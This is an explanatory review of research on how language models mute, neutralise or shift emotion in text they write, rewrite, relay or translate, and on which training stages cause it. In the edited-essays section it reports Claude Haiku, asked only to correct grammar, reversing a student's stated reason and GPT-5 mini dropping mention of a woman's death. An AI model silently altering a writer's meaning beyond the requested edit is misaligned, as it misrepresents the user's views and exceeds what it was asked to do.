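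The same failure could affect the news and climate studies, because their classifier was also trained on human writing. It may label text neutral when a model expresses anger in an unfamiliar way, creating a neutral shift that readers wouldn't notice. The ban on emotion words probably made the failure much worse here than it would be for a news paragraph, so 0.18 shouldn't be taken as the classifier's accuracy on model text in general.

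A classifier trained and tested on one model's tweets scored between 0.72 (Llama 3) and 0.95 (GPT-4o). The higher score suggests that GPT-4o follows a recognisable pattern for each emotion. Its tweets for one emotion may therefore span a narrower range, with a hundred angry tweets all angry in the same way, but the study doesn't measure how much they vary.

### More emotional than people

Some comparisons contradict the general pattern of model text being more neutral. Terčon and Dobrovoljc report that Markowitz and colleagues (2023) found AI-generated hotel reviews to be more emotional than human ones, as well as more descriptive and harder to read. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 examples of human misinformation about Covid-19 and had it write more. The generated misinformation tended to be more emotionally charged and used more attention-grabbing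 language.

Other results in the survey support the usual pattern. Three studies, covering tweets, answers to questions and medical text, found that model text is more neutral than human text. Model text also contains fewer uses of the verb "hate" and of phrases such as "felt sick", and it rarely contains rude or aggressive expressions. Less frequent use of "hate" could by itself noticeably lower a text's anger score on the intensity lexicon.

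Of the survey's 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5 and 40 examined English. Their agreement that model text is neutral in tone may therefore apply more to GPT-3.5, an early assistant, than to language models in general.

### Which kind of shift, and which emotions

The table sorts the results by the three meanings of muted emotion.

| Kind of text | Positive shift | Neutral shift | Narrowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
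| News paragraphs | small | yes, the larger part | not measured |
| Climate posts | in some continuations and answers | yes, especially in answers | not measured |
| Websites | large | unlikely | not measured for emotion |
| Simulated conversations | yes, except o3 against TopicalChat | probably, from fewer emotion words | claimed, but spread not tested |
| Tweets for a set emotion | large for some models, reversed for disgust | Tone can't show it | possible |
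| Hotel reviews | direction not reported | reversed | not measured |
| Misinformation | direction not reported | reversed | not measured |

Part of this pattern comes from how the studies measure emotion. When text loses anger, a classifier with a neutral label will tend to rate it as more neutral, while a single scale from negative to positive will rate it as more positive. If a model deleted every angry sentence from a set of texts and changed nothing else, the news study's classifier would show a shift towards neutral and VADER would show a shift towards positive. Some of the disagreement over whether models are flat or cheerful may therefore come from different descriptions of the same change.

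The empty column on range is a gap in the evidence. Claims that machine-generated text lacks emotional variety are common, but these comparisons mostly infer the narrowing from averages or from repetitive content. Several of the researchers could easily measure it by taking the standard deviation of scores they have already computed.

Anger, fear and disgust seem to fall more than sadness, but this conclusion depends heavily on the news study, where the first three fell and sadness rose, both on average and in each of the six models. The climate data weakly support it, since sadness differed least between human and model text. Gemma's continuations of posts point the other way, because they kept the sadness of only 13% of sad posts but the anger of 34% of angry posts. However, Gemma produced angry text from all kinds of posts, so some of the angry posts would have had angry continuations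 anyway. The website and conversation studies can't be used for this comparison because they combine all negative emotions into one score.

If the pattern in news holds for other kinds of writing, model-written text loses more agitation than unpleasantness. A model's subdued report of a death can be labeled "sadness", while a journalist's account of how the death happened might have been labeled "fear". The intensity lexicon might not show this difference, because its sadness list also contains words for violent events, and a subdued account would lose those too.

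### Prompts, genres and human baselines

The task given to a model affects the emotion in its text. For Xu and colleagues' models, anger and fear were generally stronger when the model continued a post as its author than when it answered as a chatbot. A model asked to continue a text has another writer's voice to imitate, while a model given only a post tends to reply as an assistant. In Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey, only 9 of the 44 studies used more than one prompt, and none compared the language that the different prompts produced.

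Genre may explain why the generated hotel reviews were emotional but the generated answers were neutral. A tuned model may exaggerate the tone typical of each genre, which would make its answers more even-tempered than people's, its reviews more enthusiastic and its misinformation more alarming. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues propose nearly the opposite for base models, which they think blur the differences between genres and so drift towards a common middle. If so, generated reviews should be less emotional than real ones. Both explanations could be true of different kinds of model. An experiment could test them by having the same base and tuned models write reviews, news and answers, and scoring all the texts with one instrument. The only extensive genre comparison in the survey, Sardinha (2024), found that model-written essays, news and conversations were all less personally involved than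 human ones, but it did not measure emotion.

The choice of human text can matter as much as the choice of model. Datasets labelled for anger contain very angry writing, which makes almost any model look mild. Journalists know facts that the models lack, and people who post about climate change have chosen a subject they care about, while the model was assigned it. In the chatroom study, whether o3 showed a positive shift depended on which of two groups of paid strangers it was compared with. It matched the people in TopicalChat, who had been given articles and facts to discuss, but was more positive than those in PersonaChat, who were getting to know each other in character.

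## What models do to the emotion in text they rewrite, relay or translate

When a model rewrites a human text, the original serves as the baseline. The model has the full original, so missing facts can't explain a milder tone, though they might in the news study. The topic and purpose usually stay the same too. If the new version scores lower for anger, either the model removed some anger or the instrument measures anger differently in the two versions.

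Comparing each text with its own rewrite also reduces noise. If the originals' scores have a standard deviation of *s*_O, the rewrites' scores have one of *s*_R, and the two sets have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the change is

$$s_{\text{change}}^2=s_O^2+s_R^2-2\rho\, s_O s_R$$

Suppose emotion scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 in both the human texts and the model's versions of them, and the correlation between paired scores is 0.8. The change in score within a pair then has a standard deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.028 for the difference between two unrelated texts. A hundred pairs would give the same precision as comparing 500 human texts with 500 unrelated model texts.

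The design still needs a control group of human rewriters, because anyone who rewords a text changes its tone a little. Regression to the mean could also affect the results, because some extreme scores, as with the climate posts labelled angry, are partly due to measurement error, which may not recur when the rewrite is scored.

### Rephrased tweets and reviews

Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, and published the results in the journal PNAS Nexus in February 2025. An earlier version, described in Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, used GPT-4 to rephrase tweets and VADER to score them. VADER gives each text one net score, from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

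Positive and negative tweets both became more neutral, but the negative ones moved further towards zero, so the average sentiment shifted in a positive direction. Eshghi also says that the variation in sentiment fell, which is direct evidence that the range between texts narrowed.

Regression to the mean could explain why the most extreme tweets became milder, but it can't easily explain the fall in variation. If paraphrasing only reshuffled VADER's errors, some mild tweets would become more extreme as the extreme ones became milder, and the spread would stay about the same. Reshuffling the errors also wouldn't make the average more positive.

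The effect persisted across models and prompts, including prompts that told the model to preserve the original sentiment, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. Amazon product reviews showed a similar shift. The change in the tweets was statistically significant, but in a sample of 50,000, even a small loss of emotion could be.

A sentiment classifier produced different results for Amazon reviews. *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024) describes attempts to remove the sentiment from reviews while keeping the topic. When GPT-4 only paraphrased the reviews, as a comparison, the classifier identified the sentiment slightly more accurately than in the originals. After a series of prompts meant to remove the sentiment, the classifier was still right about 75.7% of the time.

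These results are compatible with a neutral shift, since a model can preserve whether a customer was pleased while losing some of the intensity. A review that moves from −0.8 to −0.4 is still clearly negative, so a classifier that only labels reviews positive or negative will still get it right. Paraphrasing may even help the classifier by clearing up spelling mistakes and sarcasm.

The lost strength can matter to researchers who study public opinion. When Wang and colleagues repeated earlier research on attitudes to climate change using rephrased tweets, the results differed noticeably from those with the original tweets. Some researchers now rephrase posts deliberately. *Identifying Public Response Topics* describes using models to rewrite replies to tweets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in a style closer to the agency's own, before sorting the replies by topic.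 This may make the topics easier to find, but anyone who measured emotion in the rewritten replies would partly be measuring the model's tone.

Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. The first is a statistical model that estimates a tweet's original sentiment from the rephrased version. ScienceBlog reports that it worked in tests, but to use it on real data, researchers would need to know which tweets a language model had rewritten. The statistical model also can't recover every difference. If tweets that scored −0.8 and −0.4 are rephrased in nearly the same words, researchers can't tell from the new versions which original was more negative. The second correction is to fine-tune the language model so that its paraphrases keep more of the emotion, which helps only if people use that version.

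### Edited essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes the human control group that a rewriting study needs. It uses a public dataset from 2021, before ChatGPT, in which 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars and revised it after an expert commented on the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They tried five kinds of instruction, from correcting only the grammar to expanding the essay.

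They measured emotional tone with the association lexicon, as the density of matching words. For general revisions, the changes from the first draft were as follows:

| Words in the lexicon's list for | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | typically under 5% | +37% to +54% |
| Trust | typically under 5% | +17% to +53% |
| Negative | typically under 5% | +24% to +38% |

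The models therefore increased both positive and negative wording. Positive words increased more, but the balance shifted only modestly. If positive words rose by 45% and negative words by 31%, both near the middle of their ranges, the ratio of positive to negative words would rise by about 11%.

According to the paper's introduction, the models roughly doubled both positive and negative language. That would be a 100% rise, about twice the largest figure in the table. Length might explain some of the discrepancy, because an essay that is a third longer and has 50% more positive words per hundred contains twice as many in total. The table's percentages are the better guide to density.

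The students changed less of everything, so some of the contrast could reflect how much the models rewrote. GPT-5 mini's revisions moved nearly three times as far from the draft's vocabulary as the students' did. But positive words rose at least seven times as much as in a typical student revision, which more rewriting alone probably doesn't explain.

The models also didn't always keep the writer's opinion, which weakens the assumption that a rewrite differs from its source only in tone. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It still concluded that America was not ready, without the "perhaps", but reversed the student's reason. Some of the added positive wording may therefore come from a more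 favourable view of the cars.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access. The participants decided how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with. An essay that takes no side can also have an emotional tone, for example if it describes both the joys and the miseries of wealth.

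### Why word counts rose when sentiment became more neutral

The tweet study found that rewriting moves text towards neutral, while the essay study found that it adds emotional words. The studies used different instruments, which can produce opposite results for the same change. The invented example below shows counts per 100 words for one angry text and one cheerful text. The net score is the positive count minus the negative count.

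| | Positive words | Negative words | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry text, original | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Angry text, rewritten | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Cheerful text, original | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Cheerful text, rewritten | 8 | 4 | +4 |

On average, positive words rise by 50% and negative words by 38%, as in the essays. Yet both texts' scores move towards zero, and the angry text's score moves further, as in the tweets, because the model adds most of its new words to the weaker side of each text, whether positive or negative.

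If the model instead added words in proportion to those already there, the results would conflict. The angry text would have 1.5 positive and about 8.3 negative words, and its net score would fall from −5 to about −6.8. Averages over all 86 essays can't show which pattern occurred. Researchers could find out by reporting the changes separately for essays whose wording was originally mostly positive and those where it was mostly negative.

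The association lexicon also ignores how strong words are. Suppose negative words became 31% more common, but their mean intensity fell from 0.60 to 0.45. The sum of intensities per word of text would be almost unchanged, because 1.31 × 0.75 is 0.98. Replacing one "hate" with two milder words would count as an increase in the essay study but could count as a decrease with the intensity lexicon.

More formal vocabulary probably contributed as well. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and determiners, such as "the" and "this", by 25% to 50%, and they increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. Removing pronouns and determiners raises the density of all the other words. If a model removes four of the eight pronouns and four of the ten determiners in a 100-word passage, that density rises by about 9%, a small part of the reported increase. The extra adjectives may matter more, because an adjective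 is much more likely than a pronoun to be on an emotion list.

Standard vocabulary is also more likely to appear in a general word list. Claude Haiku replaced "perks" with "benefits", which means nearly the same thing but is more likely to be listed. But a word list can miss a loss of feeling. One student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman", which GPT-5 mini changed to a "fatal Arizona collision". If the lexicon lists both "death" and "fatal", the count stays the same, although the sentence no longer mentions the woman.

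VADER gives extra weight to exclamation marks and words in capitals, which are common in tweets and rare in student essays. If a model changes "This is a DISGRACE!!!" to "This is a disgrace.", the VADER score moves closer to neutral even though the words are the same. The association lexicon would record no change. Readers would probably agree that some anger has gone, so this part of the neutral shift seems real.

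VADER does detect at least some emotion in model wording, though. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare sentences written by people and by models. The average score was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. If VADER couldn't detect the way models express emotion, GPT-4o's average should have been closer to zero than the human one.

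Genre is harder to rule out. A tweet often expresses strong feeling that a paraphrase can only match or weaken, while a student's essay on self-driving cars is fairly dry to begin with, so an editor can add persuasive words. The instructions also differed, since rephrasing means keeping the same message and a general revision is meant to improve the essay. However, the models increased adjectives by 40% to 87% even when told to make only minimal edits, so the style changed without a request for improvement.

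### Chains of retellings

Text may pass through several models before a person reads it, as when one model condenses a news report and another adapts it for a new audience. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied an extreme version of this with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a text and told it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this until the text had been retold 100 times. They ran 100 separate chains for each condition.

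Texts that began with different levels of emotional intensity converged on a muted, analytical style. Intensity fell most for negative emotions that involve a judgement of wrongdoing, such as outrage at an injustice.

Convergence is different from a steady loss of emotion. A simple model treats each retelling as moving a text part of the way towards a default level *a*:

$$E_t=a+r^{t}(E_0-a)$$

Here *E*₀ is the original intensity, *E*ₜ is the intensity after *t* retellings, and *r* is the share of the distance from the default that remains after each step. With invented values of 0.3 for *a* and 0.8 for *r*, a text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.50 after five steps, while one that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.23. After 20 steps they are at 0.31 and 0.30. Such a chain narrows the range between texts even if some of them become slightly more emotional.

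In a related experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara followed 26 details of an invented news article about library renovations through 100 retellings by a model. On average, 8.8 details survived. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 retellings, after which the text was stable. Names and places lasted longest, while quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. News reports often express anger or worry through quotations. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader did not restore the lost details. If emotion fades in a similar pattern, a short chain of retellings could remove much of it.

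The instruction to pass on the important parts makes some loss likely, because a model may leave out emotional wording as unimportant. The results therefore apply more to condensing text than to rewriting in general, and they come from one model.

Unlike studies that rely entirely on automatic scores, this one also had people read the texts, either in the original or in a version that had gone through the whole chain. Those who read the relayed versions rated them as more credible and polished, but felt less emotional resonance and remembered fewer facts. Resonance is a reader's response, so it doesn't directly measure the emotional tone of the wording, but the result does suggest that the muting is large enough for people to feel.

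Ghafouri and Ferrara had no human chains for comparison, but they cite earlier research in which emotional content had an advantage as it spread among people. If that holds for these texts, people retelling them would also shorten and simplify them, but would keep more of the outrage than the model did.

### Literary translation

A translator has less freedom than an editor because each sentence must keep the meaning of the source. Any change in emotion is therefore more likely to come from word choice than from new arguments. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared Italian versions of 121 segments from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. The versions were a published human translation, drafts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model, and the same drafts after professional literary translators had corrected them (post-editing).

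The study scored the translations with the Italian Emotive Lexicon, which covers the same eight emotions as the NRC lexicons. The lexicon's creators asked Italian speakers for words they associated with each emotion, then used those words to find others that occur in similar contexts. A word's score for an emotion reflects how closely its use resembles the use of words typical of that emotion. "Intensity" in this study therefore means how close a word is to an emotion, rather than how strongly the word conveys it. The study also averages each word's closeness to all eight emotions, so a word closely tied to anger alone can score lower than one loosely related to all eight.

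In the human translation, 33.3% of the counted words matched the lexicon. The table gives the same percentage for the other versions, calculated from the study's word counts. It also shows how many of the human translation's 20 most intense sentences kept a similar intensity in each one.

| System | Share matched: draft | Share matched: post-edited | Intense sentences kept: draft | Intense sentences kept: post-edited | Overall intensity after post-editing |
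|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.0% | 32.7% | 5 | 8 | slightly higher |
| GPT-4 | 32.7% | 32.6% | 6 | 7 | much higher |
| Mistral | 31.4% | 32.4% | 6 | 4 | lower |

All the drafts match the lexicon less often than the human translation, but the differences are small. With about 2,200 words per version, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 1.4 points between two unrelated texts. Mistral's translation had 14% fewer matches than the human one, mostly because it was 9% shorter.

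Castaldo and colleagues conclude that post-editing brings the drafts closer to the human translation. The evidence is weak for the quantity of emotional words. The translators raised the number of matches in every draft, but they also made the texts longer, and matches rose as a share of all words only in Mistral's draft. The results for intensity vary by system. Post-editing sharply raised the overall intensity of GPT-4's draft but restored only one more of its intense sentences, while GPT-3.5's draft gained three. Mistral's draft lost two, and its overall intensity fell.

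Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators working on Mistral's poorer draft spent their effort fixing errors and had little left for style. That is plausible, but the changes involve only one to three sentences per system. The printed percentages also don't match a total of 20 sentences. Five preserved sentences are listed as 38% and eight as 62%, which would be correct for a total of 13.

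Regression to the mean is a problem here as well. The researchers picked the sentences in which the human translation was most intense, so almost any other translation would score lower on them, even one by a second human translator. Without a second human translation to compare against, the low preservation rates don't show that the models muted the emotion in Atwood's most intense passages.

A larger experiment went in the other direction, from Italian into English. It used about a million tokens of science fiction from Wattpad, a website where amateur writers publish stories. The two translation systems were TowerPlus-2B, a small language model, and NLLB, an older neural translation model. Measured with the multilingual version of the association lexicon, both translations contained more emotional words than the Italian originals.

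The lexicon itself could have produced that increase. Its Italian entries are machine translations, and Italian verbs have many more forms than English ones, so an Italian text may match fewer entries even if its English translation conveys the same emotion. When Castaldo and colleagues checked the result with an emotion classifier and a model that predicts valence, arousal and dominance, the direction of the shift depended on which tool they used.

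Comparing the two English translations with each other avoids this problem. TowerPlus used more words for trust (p = 0.0013), surprise (p = 0.0032) and anticipation (p = 0.0436) than NLLB. If the researchers tested all eight emotions, a strict significance threshold would be 0.05/8, or about 0.006, which trust and surprise meet but anticipation does not. The extra trust vocabulary resembles the result for the essays. The two systems differed most on highly emotional passages and agreed on calm ones, so an average over a whole book would understate the difference where the emotion is strongest.

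### Effects that depend on the instrument

| Rewritten material | Instrument | Amount of emotional wording | Balance of positive and negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | VADER | a net score can't show it | more positive |
| Essays | association lexicon | higher | slightly more positive |
| Novel, English to Italian | Italian Emotive Lexicon | slightly lower | not reported |
| Stories, Italian to English | association lexicon | higher | more trust words than an older system |

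Both increases in emotional wording were measured with the association lexicon, which does not record how strong an emotion is and may favour standard English vocabulary. The relayed texts lost emotion, and human readers responded to them less strongly. These results make it doubtful that models generally make rewritten text more emotional, though they may well do so with dry essays.

The change in the balance between positive and negative emotion is more consistent. Negative tweets moved further towards neutral than positive ones, the edited essays gained more positive words than negative ones, and the retellings lost morally charged negative emotions most. The reduced variation among tweets and the convergence of the retellings are also good evidence that rewriting narrows the emotional range across texts. These results don't separate anger from fear or sadness, because VADER combines them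 and the essay results above give separate figures only for trust.

The 86 essays and the code for revising them are public, so researchers could score the same revisions with VADER, the association lexicon and the intensity lexicon. If the density of negative words rose while their mean intensity fell, the models replaced strong feeling with more frequent but mild disapproval. If both rose, the shift toward neutral in tweets probably doesn't extend to essays.

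## At which training stage the emotional tone changes

The rewriting studies tested finished assistants, so their results can't show whether the muting began in pretraining or later. Answering that takes checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of its training. If every checkpoint continues the same texts, and researchers compare the results with the same human writing, the final gap splits into steps:

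$$x_{\text{final}}-x_{H}=(x_{\text{base}}-x_{H})+(x_{\text{SFT}}-x_{\text{base}})+(x_{\text{DPO}}-x_{\text{SFT}})+(x_{\text{final}}-x_{\text{DPO}})$$

Here *x* is an emotion score, such as the share of angry sentences, and *H* is the human text. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, DPO is direct preference optimisation, and the last step is whatever training follows DPO. The first difference on the right is the part of the gap from pretraining, and the other three are from post-training.

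### Four checkpoints of one model

Few developers publish all these checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *Narrative Flattening* used four versions of an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final one after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each version received the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a human short story and continued it five times. The real ending served as the human reference. The stories came from three sources:

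- *The New Yorker*: 3,023 stories published between 1945 and 2019
- *Tell Me a Story*: 230 stories that 28 writers wrote from set prompts in workshops
- StoryStar: 100 stories from a website where anyone can publish

A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, and an appendix reports fear and sadness separately. These are its results for *The New Yorker*, as percentages of sentences:

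| Emotion family | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth (joy, love, gratitude and similar) | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
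| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

The base model scored 26.7 points higher on conflict than the human authors did. SFT lowered the score by 36.1 points, which alone took it well below the human level. DPO lowered it by another 2.2 points and the last stage by 0.7, leaving a final gap of −12.3. Surprise and curiosity stayed above the human level until DPO, which roughly halved them. The last stage changed little.

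The final model shows a neutral shift but not a positive one, since warmth ends slightly below the human level. Among the negative emotions, only conflict is muted. Fear and sadness end a little above the human level, whereas fear fell in every model in the news study.

But a sentence label doesn't record how strong the fear is. Johndrow's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes a study by Alex Reinhart and colleagues in which versions of Llama used the word "unease" 60 to 100 times as often as people did. A story full of unease and a story full of terror could have the same share of fearful sentences, but the intensity lexicon might distinguish them because the fear words in the first would have a lower mean intensity.

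The study adds together conflict, surprise and curiosity and calls the total affective charge. It found that the differences in this charge between the three sources also narrowed. In the human endings, the charge was 41.0% for *The New Yorker*, 26.5% for *Tell Me a Story* and 23.2% for StoryStar, a gap of 17.8 points. The final model's gap was 3.3 points, so it wrote with about the same charge whichever kind of story it had to continue. The gap was 45.8 points in the base model, 12.3 after SFT and 3.6 after DPO, so most of the narrowing had happened by the end of preference training. The study doesn't report how much emotion varied from story to story within a source, so its evidence on range concerns genres and not individual texts.

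### Muting or editing

*Narrative Flattening* reports two results that count against the idea that post-training merely cuts melodrama, as a good editor would, from a base model that writes 46.7% conflict. The final model overshoots the human level of conflict and ends farther from it than the base model was. It also moves away from *The New Yorker*, the source with the strictest human editors, more sharply than from any other source.

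In the study's figures, conflict went from 26.7 points above the human level in the base model to 12.3 below it in the final model, and surprise and curiosity went from 11.5 above to 8.0 below. Both overshot the human level but ended closer to it than they began. Only neutral wording ended slightly farther away, at 16.4 points compared with 15.5 for the base model. The final model's total charge was also closer to that of the human *New Yorker* stories than the base model's was.

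The other two sources give a better reply. The table shows the percentage of sentences labelled as conflict.

| Source | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tell Me a Story* | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| StoryStar | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Conflict in the base model's stories was already close to the human level, yet post-training cut it by about half. Most of the drop came from SFT in *Tell Me a Story* and from DPO in StoryStar.

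The shift toward neutral sentences is less general. On StoryStar, 38.8% of the final model's sentences were neutral, almost the same as the 38.6% in human stories. Some other emotion must have replaced the missing conflict there, but the study reports a breakdown of the remaining emotions only for *The New Yorker*.

### Prompt format, temperature and classifier errors

The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned versions received it in a chat message with instructions to finish the story in the same style and voice. Both the training and the prompt therefore change between the base model and SFT.

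As a check, the researchers gave the base model similar instructions as plain text. On *The New Yorker*, its charge fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, compared with 36.5% after SFT, so the instructions explain about a quarter of the drop. They may explain a larger share of the fall in conflict, because they lowered conflict while raising surprise and curiosity. On the other two sources, they barely changed the charge.

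Temperature is a bigger worry. This setting controls how adventurously a model picks words. If a word has probability *p*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the model samples from

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model picks words using the probabilities it learned. A lower temperature makes it pick the most likely words more often, and a higher one makes it pick rare words more often. Suppose the model gives "said" a probability of 80% and "snapped" 20%. It would write "snapped" about 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and about 24% at 1.2.

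*Narrative Flattening* used 1.2 throughout. That can make a base model ramble, and it seems to have done so in the *New Yorker* continuations, which average about 41 words per sentence, against 16 in the human endings and 15 in the final model's. A longer sentence is more likely to contain something angry or puzzled, and it still gets only one label. So the 46.7% probably overstates how much conflict the base model learned from pretraining. On StoryStar, the base model's sentences were also about twice as long as the human ones, so its near-human score there is less exact than it looks.

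The comparison between SFT and DPO avoids most of these confounds, because the two versions had the same prompts and, outside *The New Yorker*, wrote sentences of about the same length. Conflict still fell by 1.8 points (about a fifth) on *Tell Me a Story* and by 2.6 (nearly a third) on StoryStar. It also fell by 2.2 points on *The New Yorker*, but sentences there averaged about 23 words after SFT and 16 after DPO, which may explain part of that drop. Preference training's effect on conflict is smaller than the headline figures for post-training, but the evidence for it is less confounded.

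In a test on 1,000 sentences, the classifier found 52% of those with conflict, and about two-thirds of the sentences it labelled as conflict were labelled correctly. The researchers argue that such errors affect human and model text equally and so can only shrink the measured gap. In their simulation, a true gap of about 20 points would be measured as 10.3 points.

That argument requires equal error rates, but the test sentences all came from literary prose outside the experiment, and none were model continuations. In the experiment with tweets written to express a set emotion, a classifier trained on human text did very badly on model text. If OLMo's tuned versions express anger in ways the classifier misses, part of the measured fall in conflict isn't real. GPT-5.5 also supplied the classifier's training labels, though these agreed fairly well with the labels of three human annotators.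 Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its top label raised the final model's charge on *The New Yorker* from 20.7% to 24.2% and hardly changed the human figure, so the gap doesn't depend on using only the top label.

### Other model families

The study repeated the test with base and tuned versions of three other models, without the checkpoints in between. Each cell shows the base model's charge, then the tuned model's, with the human level in brackets. The human level for each source varies slightly between models because the study recalculated it using the stories available for each model.

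| Model | *The New Yorker* | *Tell Me a Story* | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 79.2 → 20.7 (41.0) | 44.9 → 19.5 (26.5) | 33.4 → 17.3 (23.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

Emotional charge falls in every cell, which is good evidence that post-training generally lowers it in fiction. The evidence for a general overshoot is weaker. The tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma all end within about two points of the human level on *The New Yorker* and above it on the other two sources. For these three models, the editing explanation fits the charge scores rather well. Llama also doesn't show the convergence between genres, since its tuned version wrote more charged continuations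 for the two amateur sources than for *The New Yorker*.

A model can have a human-like charge even when its anger is muted. After SFT, OLMo had a charge of 36.6% on *The New Yorker*, close to the human 41.0%, but its conflict was only about half the human level. Extra surprise and curiosity made up most of the difference. The same could be true of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but the study doesn't give their conflict separately.

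### Preference training at second hand

The training stages are less separate than their names suggest. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and that GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for DPO.

OpenAI had already tuned those GPT models on preferences. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained with a similar recipe, SFT taught it to imitate assistants whose tone already reflected preference training. The large fall in conflict at SFT could then be partly due to the preference training of those assistants. The changes at each stage are therefore not enough to conclude that SFT matters a great deal and preference training hardly at all.

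The OLMo developers also trained versions directly from the base model using reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, with separate versions for mathematics, code and following instructions. Scoring stories written by these versions would show whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes emotional tone on its own.

### When post-training adds negative emotion

Post-training can also make a model sound more distressed. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight turns, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B had reached 5 or more, with replies that included "I give up", apologies and crying emoticons. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was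 below 1%.

In one experiment, base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued the same half-written replies. The three base models expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration. Post-training raised it in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When the half-written reply was still calm, tuned Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for base Gemma and none for tuned Qwen and OLMo.

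The half-written replies all came from Gemma's own frustrated answers, which could have biased the test towards Gemma, so Claude paraphrased them first to reduce this risk. The topic is also narrow, since a model's complaints about its own failure are not the same as anger in a story. But the result shows that post-training does not always mute negative emotion. Post-training reduced the emotional charge of Gemma 3's fiction but increased the frustration in its replies under pressure.

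Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm reply as the preferred answer and a frustrated one as the rejected answer. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the effect carried over to other kinds of question. The researchers chose what changed, unlike in a comparison of checkpoints, and their result shows that a very small amount of preference training can remove most expressions of one negative emotion. But they picked the pairs to favor calmness, so ordinary preference data may not have the same effect.

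### Optimism in judgement

A model can write cheerfully about a plan and still give it a poor chance of success. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied the second of these, the judgement. For 60 scenarios, such as someone sitting an exam, they asked models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. They scored the answers, in percent, as

$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\big(100-P(\text{failure})\big)$$

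and called a positive score optimistic. They compared eleven base models with their tuned versions. Post-training raised the score in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points, and lowered it in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2.

Post-training raised Llama's optimism score and lowered Qwen's. The score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so a positive score means that a model tends to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question names, good or bad, and not that it is optimistic. A very hopeful model that answers 95% for success and 5% for failure scores 0, while one that answers 60% to both questions scores +20. GPT-5.4-mini was hardly optimistic, averaging about 57% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones, yet its score of +13.1 was among the highest of the sixteen models in the main test.

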